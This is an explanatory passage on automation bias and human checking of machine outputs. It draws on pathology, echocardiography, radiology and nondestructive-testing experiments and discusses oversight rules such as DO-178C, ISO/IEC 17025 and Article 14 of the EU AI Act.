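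Measuring the shaft again would give a careful inspector false reassurance. Ten readings between 20.005 and 20.007 mm would show that the system is consistent, but all ten would be low by about the same amount, so averaging them would reduce the scatter without removing the error.

### What a reference artefact exposes

A reference artefact can reveal the error because somebody knows its true size. Suppose a calibration laboratory has certified a cylinder at 20.000 mm with an expanded uncertainty of 0.001 mm. The cylinder has the same matt coating as the shafts, and the camera system reads it as 19.994 mm. Laboratories judge such a difference with a score called E_n:

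E_n = (reading − reference value) / √(U² + U_ref²)

U and U_ref are the expanded uncertainties of the reading and the reference value. Here E_n is −0.006 / √(0.003² + 0.001²), or about −1.9. A score between −1 and 1 means the two uncertainties can account for the difference. This score is well outside that range, so either the system has an error that its stated uncertainty doesn't include, or something is wrong with the reference.

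The score tests both the reading and its claimed uncertainty. If the supplier had claimed an uncertainty of 0.006 mm, E_n would have been −0.99, just inside the limit. The guard band would also have been twice as wide, so the factory would have rejected any shaft that read more than 20.004 mm, including this one. Honestly stating the larger uncertainty would have protected the customer, but the factory would also have rejected more good shafts.

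The test works only if the artefact has the same kind of surface that caused the error. Most reference cylinders are polished steel. If the model was trained on polished steel, it might read such a cylinder as exactly 20.000 mm, for an E_n of 0, while still reading every coated shaft 0.006 mm low. The factory would then have a new certificate and wrongly trust its measurements of coated shafts. To avoid this, it could have a laboratory measure a few of its own coated shafts with a contact probe, which doesn't depend on how the surface reflects light, and use those shafts as references. Similarly, software that sizes cracks from eddy-current signals needs reference cracks that resemble the real ones.

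Somebody therefore has to notice that the surface has changed. The inspector can't see an error of 0.006 mm, but can easily see that today's shafts are grey and yesterday's were shiny. This check by eye is still useful, but it depends on the inspector knowing which surfaces the system has been tested on. An inspector who watches only for a green "pass" has no reason to look at the shafts.

### Why a number is hard to check by eye

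Experts can estimate some machine-reported values by eye. One is tumour cell percentage, the share of cells in a tissue sample that are cancerous. Laboratories need it because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too little of the sample is tumour. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate the percentage by eye.

People are poor at estimating the percentage of tumour cells by eye. The percentage refers to the number of cells, not the area they cover, and cell types differ greatly in size. If each tumour cell covers three times the area of each other cell, tissue that is half covered by tumour cells has only 25 percent tumour cells.

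A wrong percentage is also harder to check than a false mark, which shows the expert where to look. A percentage summarises the whole image, so it doesn't show whether the software misclassified one cluster or missed a few cells everywhere. To check it, the expert has to redo the whole estimate, and the result may be less accurate than the software's. If experts are typically wrong by 14 percentage points, one who estimates 30 percent and is shown 40 can't tell which figure is wrong.

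Designers can have the software mark what it counted on the image, rather than report only a number. In the pathology experiment described next, experts could switch on coloured dots over the cells that the software had classed as tumour or normal. But checking the dots properly means going over the image cell by cell, much as in a manual count.

### Pathologists and suggested percentages

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with a real AI model's estimate to refer to. The model did very well on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others. In each round, ten images came with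 a ten-second countdown.

The AI helped on average. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the experts always did the round with the AI second.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert followed it across that threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong judgement and 38 overturned a right one. The 38 are 7 percent of all the estimates and a higher share of the initially correct judgements. Chance could easily explain why harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, but the count shows that a lower average error doesn't guarantee better decisions at a threshold.

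An expert can also compromise with a number by choosing a value between it and their own, which a yes-or-no mark does not allow. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a longer analysis of the same experiment, modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's estimate and 0.44 for the AI's, so the experts moved a little less than halfway towards the AI's figure, a form of anchoring.

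Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is about as accurate as you are and makes different mistakes. But the experts also moved towards bad advice. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The lower weight suggests that they partly recognised the poor estimates.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, however, because nobody repeated the task without it. Suppose an expert first estimates 60 percent for an image where the true value is 40. A second estimate will probably be closer to 40 even without help. If the AI's estimate is 42, the expert will appear to have moved towards it. Some of the 38 overturned judgements may also be ordinary variation between two attempts. The same effect exaggerates the contrast between good and bad advice, since advice counted as good when it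 was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate.

The experts overturned a right judgement equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the average error in the overturned cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. The rise in error could be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. A separate measure of reliance, averaged over all the images for each expert, also rose significantly under the countdown.

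The countdown was an unusual kind of time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another report on the experiment, explains that the software blurred the tissue image once three-quarters of the time had passed, though experts could still enter an answer. A busy pathologist is short of time because there are too many samples, but can still see each one clearly.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. Only two people were in the lowest band. Lower reliance can also be disuse, where an expert discounts the AI's figure even though it is right.

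### When two wrong numbers agree

An expert is most likely to question a machine's number when it differs from their own estimate. If both are wrong in the same direction, the agreement looks like confirmation. A pathologist who estimates 35 percent and then sees a machine reading of 32 percent will probably feel reassured, even if the true value is 20 percent.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* examined this using the same 28 people's estimates, so it is not independent evidence. It looked at cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong. It compared those where the AI's figure was wrong in the same direction as the expert's and within 15 points of it with those where the AI's figure was further away. The AI's weight was 0.60 when its figure was close and 0.43 when it was further away. Average confidence was also higher after a close figure (3.87 out of 5, compared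 with 3.24).

The difference in confidence is easier to interpret than the difference in weight. When the AI's figure is close to the expert's, any final estimate near one is also near the other, so it is hard to tell which the expert was following. A simpler measure of how far the experts moved towards the AI's figure differed much less, at 0.55 when the two figures were close and 0.49 when they were far apart. But higher confidence in a wrong answer is still a problem, because it discourages experts from checking again. The paper also cites a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians almost never revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it. Such cases made up two-thirds of the errors in that study.

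### A better starting number

Anchoring does less harm when the first number is good. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) studied ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Normally a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) traces the chamber and calculates a first value, which a cardiologist then reviews. The trial randomly assigned each of 3,495 ultrasound examinations a first value from either a sonographer or an AI model. Ten cardiologists reviewed these values without being told their source, and mostly couldn't guess it.

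The cardiologists changed the first value by more than 5 percentage points in 16.8 percent of the AI cases and 27.2 percent of the sonographer cases. This difference alone could mean that the AI's values were better or that the cardiologists checked them less. The cardiologists didn't know the source of the values, so special trust in machines is an unlikely explanation. In the AI group, their final values were also closer to the one a cardiologist had reported when the patient was originally examined, with an average difference of 6.3 points, compared with 7.2 in the sonographer group. That earlier report was independent of the AI, though it could also be wrong.

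The final values differed from the first value on the screen by an average of only 2.8 points with the AI and 3.8 with the sonographer, much less than they differed from the earlier report. He and colleagues interpreted this as anchoring in both groups. Part of the difference from the earlier report may have another cause, since two cardiologists who trace different heartbeats will get different values even without anchoring.

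The cardiologists had one advantage over the pathologists because each value came with a traced outline of the chamber. They could compare the outline with the image and adjust it, and the software then recalculated the value. The outline helped less on poor-quality images, where it is presumably hardest to judge. On those images, cardiologists changed the AI's values by about as much as the sonographers' (4.2 and 4.3 points). The trial included no deliberately wrong values, so it can't show how often the cardiologists would have caught one.

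*Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, a review, provides further evidence that software can supply a good first number. It describes a test on 602 heart examinations in which, across 23 kinds of measurement, the software disagreed with each of three human readers less than the readers disagreed among themselves. This shows consistency more than accuracy, because the software could make the same error as all three readers.

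### From doctors to metrologists

These experiments tested clinicians, so applying them to metrologists requires some inference. A machine can bias a pathologist's own estimate, but a metrologist working to thousandths of a millimetre has no estimate of their own until they measure with a second instrument, and relies entirely on the machine's figure until then.

A second instrument does not have to be as precise as the first. Suppose the inspector measures the coated shaft with a hand micrometer that has an expanded uncertainty of 0.004 mm, and reads 20.012 mm. Comparing the camera system's 20.006 mm with this reading gives an E_n of −0.006 / √(0.003² + 0.004²), or −1.2, which is enough to show that something is wrong. The shaft serves as the artefact, so the check uses the right surface.

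A micrometer reading depends partly on how the inspector holds and turns the tool. An inspector who already knows the camera system's figure may blame a different micrometer reading, such as 20.012 mm, on a clumsy grip and measure again until the two agree. The pathology results make this plausible, but measuring how often it happens would require an experiment that gives metrologists wrong machine values.

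## When the machine completes the report and the expert signs it

Some software gives the expert a finished report, such as the list of flaws that the inspector at the power plant has to sign. Each entry contains a mark, a judgement that the echo is a flaw, and a measured value.

Only a few institutes have systematically studied how people affect the reliability of nondestructive testing (NDT), according to *The Role of Humans in NDT*, BAM's interview with the psychologist Marija Bertović. Her research at BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing, covers inspectors who check software and inspectors who check one another.

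### A method that experts considered less risky

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied inspections planned for the canisters in which Sweden and Finland intend to bury spent nuclear fuel. She began by asking the people developing these inspections what could go wrong. Groups of four or five experts broke each inspection into steps and listed the possible errors. They rated every error from 1 to 3 for how likely it was, how serious its effects would be, and how likely it was to go unnoticed. Multiplying the three ratings gave a risk score between 1 and 27.

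The experts listed 68 ways data collection could fail and 90 ways evaluation could fail. The evaluation errors were also harder to recover from. An evaluator may notice a bad scan, but there may be nobody to catch a flaw the evaluator misses.

In ultrasonic, X-ray and remote-camera inspection, the experts typically considered finding the flaws the most critical step. In eddy-current inspection, software already found and measured the flaws, and the inspector checked its results. The experts gave finding, sizing and locating flaws lower risk scores here because, they said, the software had made these steps more reliable. They gave the highest score to deciding whether a signal came from a real flaw or from the shape of the part, which the inspector still did.

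They may have been right, since software can be better than people at finding flaws, but the scores aren't enough to tell. Some experts said afterwards that they had applied different standards to different methods, so Bertović compared the methods only in broad terms. Critics of such scores also object to multiplying ratings that are only ranks, because an error rated 2 isn't necessarily twice as likely as one rated 1.

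The lower scores would still understate the risk if the experts had assumed that inspectors would check as carefully as before. Suppose that without software a missed flaw rates 2 for likelihood, 3 for seriousness and 2 for going unnoticed, which multiplied together give a score of 12. Software that makes misses rarer lowers the likelihood to 1 and the score to 6. But if inspectors trust the software and check less, a miss is more likely to go unnoticed. Raising that rating to 3 brings the score to 9, which cancels half of the apparent improvement.

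When Bertović asked how to prevent the errors, the experts often suggested more automation or a second inspector. She tested both.

### Trainees who checked a finished report

The experiment on automation simulated the eddy-current job. Seventy NDT trainees received seven images of canister welds containing 36 real indications, each with a report supposedly produced by evaluation software. The report listed every indication with its size and position, and marked it on a copy of the image. After half an hour of training, the trainees had to check that the software had found all the indications and measured them correctly.

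Bertović had written the reports herself and planted seven errors in them. She left out three real indications, gave two others the wrong size, and added two false alarms. She excluded two trainees who had changed almost every recorded size, apparently because they had misunderstood the task. The other 68 left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

| Planted error | Number planted | Average number accepted |
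|---|---|---|
| Missing indication | 3 | 1.75 |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 |

Every trainee accepted at least one error. It is surprising that trainees accepted false alarms, because the report showed exactly where to look. They could zoom in and compare the intensity of the brightest pixel with the threshold for reporting. In the aneurysm study, experienced readers rejected most false marks by looking at the artery. The trainees either did not look closely or did not apply the threshold correctly.

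Bertović's usable screen recordings of 44 trainees show that about 57 percent zoomed in on all 36 indications and 39 percent measured all of them, although the written procedure required both. The trainees who accepted two or three of the missing indications had zoomed in much less often than those who accepted one or none. The difference was 1.56 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Psychologists treat anything above 0.8 as large. For wrong sizes and false alarms, the corresponding difference in zooming was 0.63.

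The larger figure probably overstates how much zooming helped. The count of 36 includes the three indications that the report left out, and a trainee who never noticed one of these had no reason to zoom in on it. Failing to notice an indication may therefore explain some of the missing zooms, rather than the reverse. Counting only the zooms on listed indications would have avoided this problem. The figure for wrong sizes and false alarms is less affected, because the report listed all of those.

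### What the trainees believed about the software

Bertović expected trainees to check less if they believed the software was very reliable. She told half of them that its results were "almost always correct" and the other half that they were "not always correct". Both groups also read that an inspector had to check the results.

The two groups of trainees rated the software's performance about equally after using it. Bertović concluded that the claim would not have affected their work either, so she did not compare how many errors each group accepted. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the claim changed their checking.

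It was also a weak test of the effect of a good reputation. The two statements are compatible, since software that is almost always correct still makes some errors. The trainees also had their own evidence of the software's reliability, because it was wrong on about 18 percent of the items and its first error always came within the first ten. Trainees who caught an error among the first seven items accepted 2.9 planted errors on average, and those who caught their first one later accepted 4.1. Catching an error may have made people more careful, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts, but careful people would also catch their first error sooner.

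Trainees who described themselves as less willing to take risks accepted, on average, 2.4 of the four wrong sizes and false alarms, compared with 1.7 for the others. Perhaps contradicting the software felt like the riskier choice. The questionnaire was not very reliable, though, and the two groups didn't differ on missing indications. Bertović suggests that employers encourage inspectors to speak up when a procedure or result looks wrong, but she does not recommend hiring risk-takers.

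### Errors that the check added

The trainees also wrongly changed some of the 31 indications that the software had reported correctly. Seventy-one percent of trainees gave at least one a wrong size, and 15 percent deleted at least one.

The check therefore reduced the number of missing indications from 3 to an average of 2.1, but it increased the number of wrong sizes from 2 to an average of 4.8. Including false alarms, the average number of errors rose from 7 to about 8.4. Leaving false alarms aside, the check was worthwhile only if a missed flaw does more than three times as much harm as a wrong size. It probably does in a canister meant to hold nuclear waste, but underestimating a crack's size can also lead someone to accept a part that should fail.

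Some trainees seem to have accepted nearly everything. Sixteen made no correct results wrong, and all sixteen accepted at least two planted errors. The eleven trainees who accepted only one planted error all made at least one correct result wrong. Another 41 accepted two or more planted errors and also made correct results wrong. Across the whole group, however, the two kinds of mistake were almost uncorrelated, so distrust of the software does not explain the wrong changes well. Bertović thinks many of those changes came from misunderstanding the sizing rule, under which a pixel counted only if it touched the others along an edge and not at a corner, or from slips with the spreadsheet that calculated the threshold.

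The experiment had no group that evaluated the images without a report, so it cannot show how many of the planted errors the trainees would have made on their own. Another of Bertović's experiments gives a rough idea. In it, 29 people, mostly NDT trainees, evaluated ultrasonic images from scratch. They missed about one of 37 indications and gave five or six the wrong size.

Those sizing errors are about as frequent as in the checked reports, which supports the idea that the trainees simply found sizing hard. The misses are much rarer than in the checked reports, where trainees accepted 58 percent of the software's omissions. This comparison suggests complacency but doesn't measure it, because the images and the inspection method were different, and the three indications that Bertović left out of the reports may have been harder than average.

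Professional inspectors might do better than these trainees, who had never evaluated this kind of data. But the professionals would also be using much better software, and would get few of the early warnings the trainees had.

### When another inspector follows

If one inspector may miss an error in the report, an obvious remedy is to add a second. NDT practitioners call this the four-eyes principle, and researchers call it human redundancy. Unlike redundant machine parts, people may change how hard they work when they know a colleague is doing the same job. They may put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing, or more if they expect the colleague to do badly.

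Bertović tested both positions in the sequence. The 29 people who evaluated the ultrasonic images did so twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would do the same task after them. They found and measured the indications equally well each time. This is modest evidence that a later check doesn't make the first inspector careless, but they did both versions in a single session and may have worked the same way out of habit.

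In the other experiment, 55 people checked a report that a colleague had supposedly written. Bertović told half of them that this colleague had many years of experience and expected that half to check less, but they didn't. Both groups found indications missing from the report and removed false alarms, but their corrected reports still contained as many wrong sizes as before.

The fictional colleague made too many errors for the test to work. Bertović had planned nine, but a later check with an algorithm found thirteen in the report, including eight wrong sizes. Errors in a third of the items would quickly undermine a good reputation, and the checkers noticed the poor work. On a seven-point scale, they typically rated the colleague 4 and themselves 5, whatever they had heard about the colleague's experience.

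Bertović also made success too easy by comparing the checked reports with the faulty ones. Anyone who corrected a few errors and added none would count as having improved the report. Testing whether the checkers searched less carefully would require comparing them with similar people who searched the same images without a report. The checkers clearly added something, but they might have found more without seeing a colleague's work.

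Other research that Bertović reviews is less encouraging. In a flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in 2000, two-person crews were no better than single operators at catching the automation's errors. Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel found in 2013 that people monitored an automated system less when they thought a partner was also monitoring it, though the effect shrank when they expected feedback on their own performance. In Conte and Jacobs (1997), students who checked transcripts in sequence with a partner or a computer made more errors when they considered the other checker reliable. Bertović's null results don't contradict these findings, because her participants had no reason to consider their partner reliable.

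### What a supervisor can see on the form

NDT practitioners in the chemical industry and other non-nuclear fields told Bertović that two people rarely inspect the same area. More often, a supervisor or an outside inspector checks the results after someone has reported a defect, and in most cases the supervisor looks only at the reporting sheet.

A supervisor can catch some errors by reading the reporting sheet, such as a length that is impossible for that weld, a missing page, or the wrong part number. But a flaw that both the software and the inspector missed does not appear on the sheet. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, the software misses 50 and the inspector finds 25 of those. The supervisor reads and signs a sheet listing 975 flaws, and the other 25 escape. If someone evaluated the original recordings without seeing the sheet, even finding only ten of the 25 would catch ten flaws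 that the supervisor could not have found by reading the sheet.

Rechecking only reported defects has a similar weakness. It can remove false alarms and correct sizing errors, but nobody looks again at recordings with no reported defect. Many inspectors also expect little from a second look. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66 percent said they were unlikely to find something a previous inspector had missed.

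The German nuclear safety standard KTA 3201.4, in the 2010 edition that Bertović quotes, requires the plant owner and an authorised inspector to independently carry out and evaluate manual ultrasonic tests of the most critical components. No such rule covered the evaluation of data from mechanised tests, where software is most likely to help. The authority could ask for a second evaluation, but the second evaluator might already know the first result. Practice also varied between plants, and because the profession is small, the two inspectors often know each other.

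Bertović recommends that the second inspector not know the first inspector's findings or decisions, and that second inspections cover larger areas, not only the places where somebody expects a fault. This takes far more work than a countersignature, because the second inspector must repeat the inspection. A plant could schedule second inspections at irregular intervals and do them more often when they turn up errors.

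### When aviation rules require a tool to be qualified

Another response is to demand more of the software, and aviation has a clear rule for when this is necessary. DO-178C (2011), a standard for software that runs on aircraft, lists the activities developers must carry out to show that their code is safe. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of these activities, and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes, the developers must qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it is reliable enough to replace the work.

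Suppose engineers must review code for a certain type of error, and a tool can search for it. The tool is a convenience and needs no qualification if the engineers still do the full review. It does need qualification if they review only the code it flags, because they are then relying on it not to miss errors in the rest.

A companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), the required level, from 1 (strictest) to 5, depends on the tool's potential impact and on how critical the aircraft software is. A tool that writes code for the most critical systems needs level 1 because it could insert an error directly into the aircraft software. A tool that could only fail to detect an error needs level 5, or level 4 if the software is more critical and the developers also use the tool's results to justify dropping other checks.

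DO-178C doesn't apply to weld inspection, but it is useful to ask there too whether someone has verified the software's output. An inspector has done so only after evaluating the whole recording, not just the flaws the software listed, but the signature is the same either way. Under a rule like aviation's, the plant would have to say which kind of review its inspectors do. If they check only the listed flaws, it would need evidence of how many flaws the software misses.

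However, the rule treats human verification as a substitute for qualification, which is reasonable only if people verify properly. In Bertović's experiment, the trainees had orders to check everything and still accepted more than half of the errors. A company could also avoid the cost of qualifying a tool by asking an engineer to verify output that nobody could examine properly in the time available.

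Software that learns from examples is also harder to qualify. A conventional tool has a written specification to test it against, but nobody can fully specify what a crack looks like. Aviation bodies are working on a development standard for machine-learning components in aircraft, which Tan describes as still a draft.

### What other rules ask of the reviewer

Outside aviation, most rules require some combination of suitable software, competent people and an authorised approval, but they are less clear about what the approver has to look at.

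ISO/IEC 17025 (2017), the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires laboratories to review and authorise results before releasing them, and to validate the software that manages their data before using it. A note allows them to treat widely used commercial software as sufficiently validated within its intended range. The standard doesn't require reviewers to return to the raw data for every result. It separately requires laboratories to monitor the validity of results, with methods such as reference materials, repeat tests and blind samples. This is the stronger protection because these methods can expose a bad measurement even if the reviewer approves everything.

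Inspection bodies work under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17020. Its 2012 edition requires inspection reports to carry a signature or other sign of approval from authorised staff. The body must also ensure that its software is adequate and monitor its inspectors' performance, normally by observing them at work. Observation is a good way to discover that an inspector skips half of a bridge, but it is less informative for screen work, because an inspector who is waiting to click "accept" looks much like one who is studying the scan.

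Recommended Practice 13 (2021), from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), extends the network's usual qualification approach to machine learning in nuclear NDT. Under that approach, an organisation writes a technical justification of why the inspection should work and then tests it on pieces with known flaws. ENIQ counts the equipment, the procedure and the personnel as parts of one inspection system, so inspectors can be tested together with their software. This matters because Bertović's trainees working with their reports had different weaknesses from the trainees or the reports alone. But people in a qualification trial know that they are being tested, and may check more carefully than they do in routine work.

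Certifying the inspector doesn't fill this gap. NDT personnel qualify at three levels, largely by showing that they can follow and write procedures. In *NDE 4.0*, Bertović and Virkkunen question whether this system will still work once inspection is automated, though they expect people to remain in charge. Bertović's trainees had not yet learned to evaluate this kind of data because initial training didn't cover it.

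Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of their own automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

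The emphasis on awareness looks optimistic. Bertović cites experiments in which telling people that an aid could make mistakes did not reduce automation bias enough. Giving experts the power to reverse an output is more useful, but only if they notice the error.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometrics. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate. Two people checking separately can still make the same mistake, for the same reason the line-up added so little to the search in Robert Williams's case.

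These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU postponed them with an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including some biometric and police systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that reads mammograms will probably fall under the later date. It is less clear whether the Act covers software that evaluates weld scans, because that depends on whether the software counts as a safety component of the plant.

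### What a signature proves

All of these arrangements end with a person's approval. Tan argues that recorded human acceptance "confers authority but not correctness". The record shows that an authorised person released the result, but not that the result is right or that the person examined the evidence.

The more often a signer refuses to sign bad reports, the more their signature should reassure the reader. Suppose one report in 20 contains a serious error, and the signer approves every correct report. If the signer catches 80 percent of the bad ones, about 1 signed report in 96 is wrong. If the signer catches 30 percent, about 1 in 28 is wrong, and if the signer reads nothing, it is still 1 in 20. The customer can't tell which kind of signer approved the report.

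An employer can learn more from the refusals. In 200 reports with that error rate, a signer who catches 80 percent of the bad ones should send back about eight, and the chance of sending back none is about 1 in 3,500. A record without refusals would therefore be strong evidence that nobody was checking. But this works only when errors are common. If one report in 500 were bad, the same signer would have a 73 percent chance of sending none of the 200 back, and the employer would need seeded faults to tell a careful signer from a careless one. Counting changes instead of refusals could mislead, because Bertović's trainees made many wrong changes.

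Signatures might make people more careful, whatever they prove afterwards. Research on social loafing offers some support for this, since people tend to put in more effort when others can identify their contribution. But making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues.

An incident from an earlier NDT study also suggests that signatures have a limited effect. Gaal and colleagues (2009) found that highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally inspect much faster. The inspectors said they feared their superiors would judge the results. Once the researchers had assured them of anonymity, they worked much as they did in practice. They normally sign their reports, so signing alone had not slowed them as much as the fear of being judged did. However, the study was not testing signatures, and slower work isn't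 necessarily better.

A signature could prove more if it came with a record of what the person had checked. Tan proposes deciding, for each piece of work, what evidence would justify accepting an AI's output and what happens if that evidence is missing. In a trial on wing spar design, an AI wrote the program that defined the spar's shape, and the program entered the analysis only after passing 23 automatic checks. Later, the calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the evidence for the calculation's accuracy fell short of a standard set beforehand, so the results went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing automatically.

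This is a single case that Tan designed and ran, so it doesn't show that the method prevents accidents. The method also suits checking a spar's dimensions better than interpreting a faint echo, because a computer can check whether a hole is in the right place without anyone recognising a crack. For the weld, a comparable record might show whether the inspector evaluated the whole recording before opening the list or checked only the listed flaws. Either arrangement could be sensible, but the customer would know which one the inspector had used.

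### Who bears the blame

After an accident, investigators will find the inspector's name on the report. In a later article on her risk analysis, *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT* (2018), Bertović describes why blame tends to fall on people in this position. They handle the work last, so their errors are the visible ones, and the accident probably would not have happened without those errors. The earlier decisions that made the errors likely, such as poor software design, an unworkable procedure or too little training, may have been in place for years.

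She argues that investigators should ask how and why the defences failed, because the same circumstances can lead different people to make the same mistake. Her experiment supports this, since all 68 trainees accepted at least one planted error. Dismissing whoever signed a particular report would have achieved little.

The argument doesn't excuse everything a signer does. Many of the recorded trainees followed the procedure and zoomed in on every indication, so those who didn't had a choice. An inspector who had the recording, and the time and training to evaluate it, but signed without opening it has failed in a duty that others manage to perform. It is much harder to blame an inspector who opened the recording, searched it and missed a faint echo that the software had also missed.

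Employers and suppliers also control things that the inspector can't. An employer who sets a daily quota that leaves two minutes for an hour's evaluation has in effect decided not to have the results checked. The supplier knows, or should know, which kinds of flaws the software misses and how often. If it advertises a detection rate measured on easy flaws, the inspector can't judge how much checking the output needs. Holding inspectors responsible for a signed result is fairest when they could see the underlying data, had time to examine it, knew the tool's error rate and could refuse to sign without being punished for the delay.

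In *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing* (2025), a talk to practitioners, Bertović listed responsibility among the unresolved problems of AI in NDT. Screen recordings like hers could help settle individual cases by showing whether an inspector never opened the scan or searched it and was mistaken, and whether the employer had allowed enough time. But inspectors who expect their superiors to use the recordings against them may zoom in on every indication just so that it is recorded, and the recording can't show whether they were paying attention.

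## Changing what the expert sees, and when

An employer can change the work instead of watching inspectors more closely. It can decide whether the inspector sees the software's answer before or after studying the scan, how much effort it takes to accept that answer, what explanation comes with it, and which cases a person reviews. Some companies now want to remove people from routine approval.

### Judging first

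The simplest change is to hide the machine's answer until the expert has recorded their own. The expert searches the image without marks to follow, or estimates a value without a number to start from, then sees the machine's answer and may revise.

This produces a list of disagreements, which shows where a second look is most useful. Suppose an inspector working alone classifies 80 percent of echoes correctly as crack or no crack, the software classifies 90 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 26 echoes in 100, and the software will be right about 18 of those. The inspector could score 90 percent by copying the software. To beat that, the inspector must resolve more than 69 percent of the disagreements correctly. Resolving 80 percent correctly would raise the overall score to about 93 percent. Both will be wrong on 2 echoes in 100, and because they agree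 on those, nothing will prompt a second look.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used this order in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, with 40 qualified radiographers (the staff who take X-ray images) and 54 students. Each received three examinations from a set of 21 covering the hand, arm and elbow. They said whether each image showed anything abnormal, then saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and judged again. After the last image, they saw the AI's diagnosis for the whole examination, with a percentage confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

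When the AI was right, accuracy rose 13.4 points, from 49.2 to 62.6 percent. When it was wrong, accuracy fell 4.8 points, from 62.3 to 57.5 percent. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers. Students reported changing their minds after 33 percent of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19 percent for radiographers.

Only the rise was statistically significant, and part of it may not be due to the AI. Participants made their initial judgements from single images but their final ones after seeing every view. If the extra views helped, the harm from wrong feedback was greater than 4.8 points. Viewing conditions were also poor, as 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation. Nobody saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show whether judging first reduced the harm. It does show that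 people will still switch to a worse answer after committing to their own.

### Why people change their answers

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists graded mammograms of 223 breasts. Four weeks later they saw their grades again, together with the software's marks and the level of suspicion it assigned. They could change the grade or their stated confidence, but had to choose a reason for each change.

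The residents changed 216 of 2,230 grades. For 37 percent of these changes, they said they had overlooked something that the software pointed out, and for 32 percent, they said they trusted the software over their own judgement. The reasons for the rest were unclear or fell under "other". Of the changes, 131 brought the grade closer to the one two experts had agreed on, and 80 took it further away. The residents also gave a biopsy-level grade to 82.3 percent of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough for a biopsy, up from 72.0 percent.

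In another 325 readings, the residents kept the grade and changed only their confidence. They attributed 83 percent of these changes to trust in the software and under 6 percent to a finding they had overlooked. Across all readings, confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6 to 47.6 percent. The software therefore reassured the residents more often than it gave them new evidence.

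When the software reported no findings and the residents changed a grade, they lowered it in 67 of 79 cases. But the software analysed only ordinary flat mammograms, whereas the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. So they sometimes lowered a grade because they were reassured by a program that had less information than they did. Nobody repeated the readings without the software, so an unknown share of all these changes would have happened anyway.

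### A direct test of judging first

A direct test has to randomly assign people to see the machine's answer either before or after judging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) did this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, with 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier testing, but made its accuracy fall from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to 60 percent on the next ten, 50 percent on the third ten, and zero on the last ten.

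Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52 percent, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 percent. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so chance could explain that gap, but the experiment provided no evidence that judging first helped.

The people who judged first knew enough to do better. Their accuracy before seeing the AI's answer held steady, and in the last three blocks it was higher than their accuracy afterwards. But their confidence in those first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 percent led people to doubt themselves when the AI disagreed. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. A real system would seldom fail as completely as this one, but a less obvious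 failure would probably be even harder to notice.

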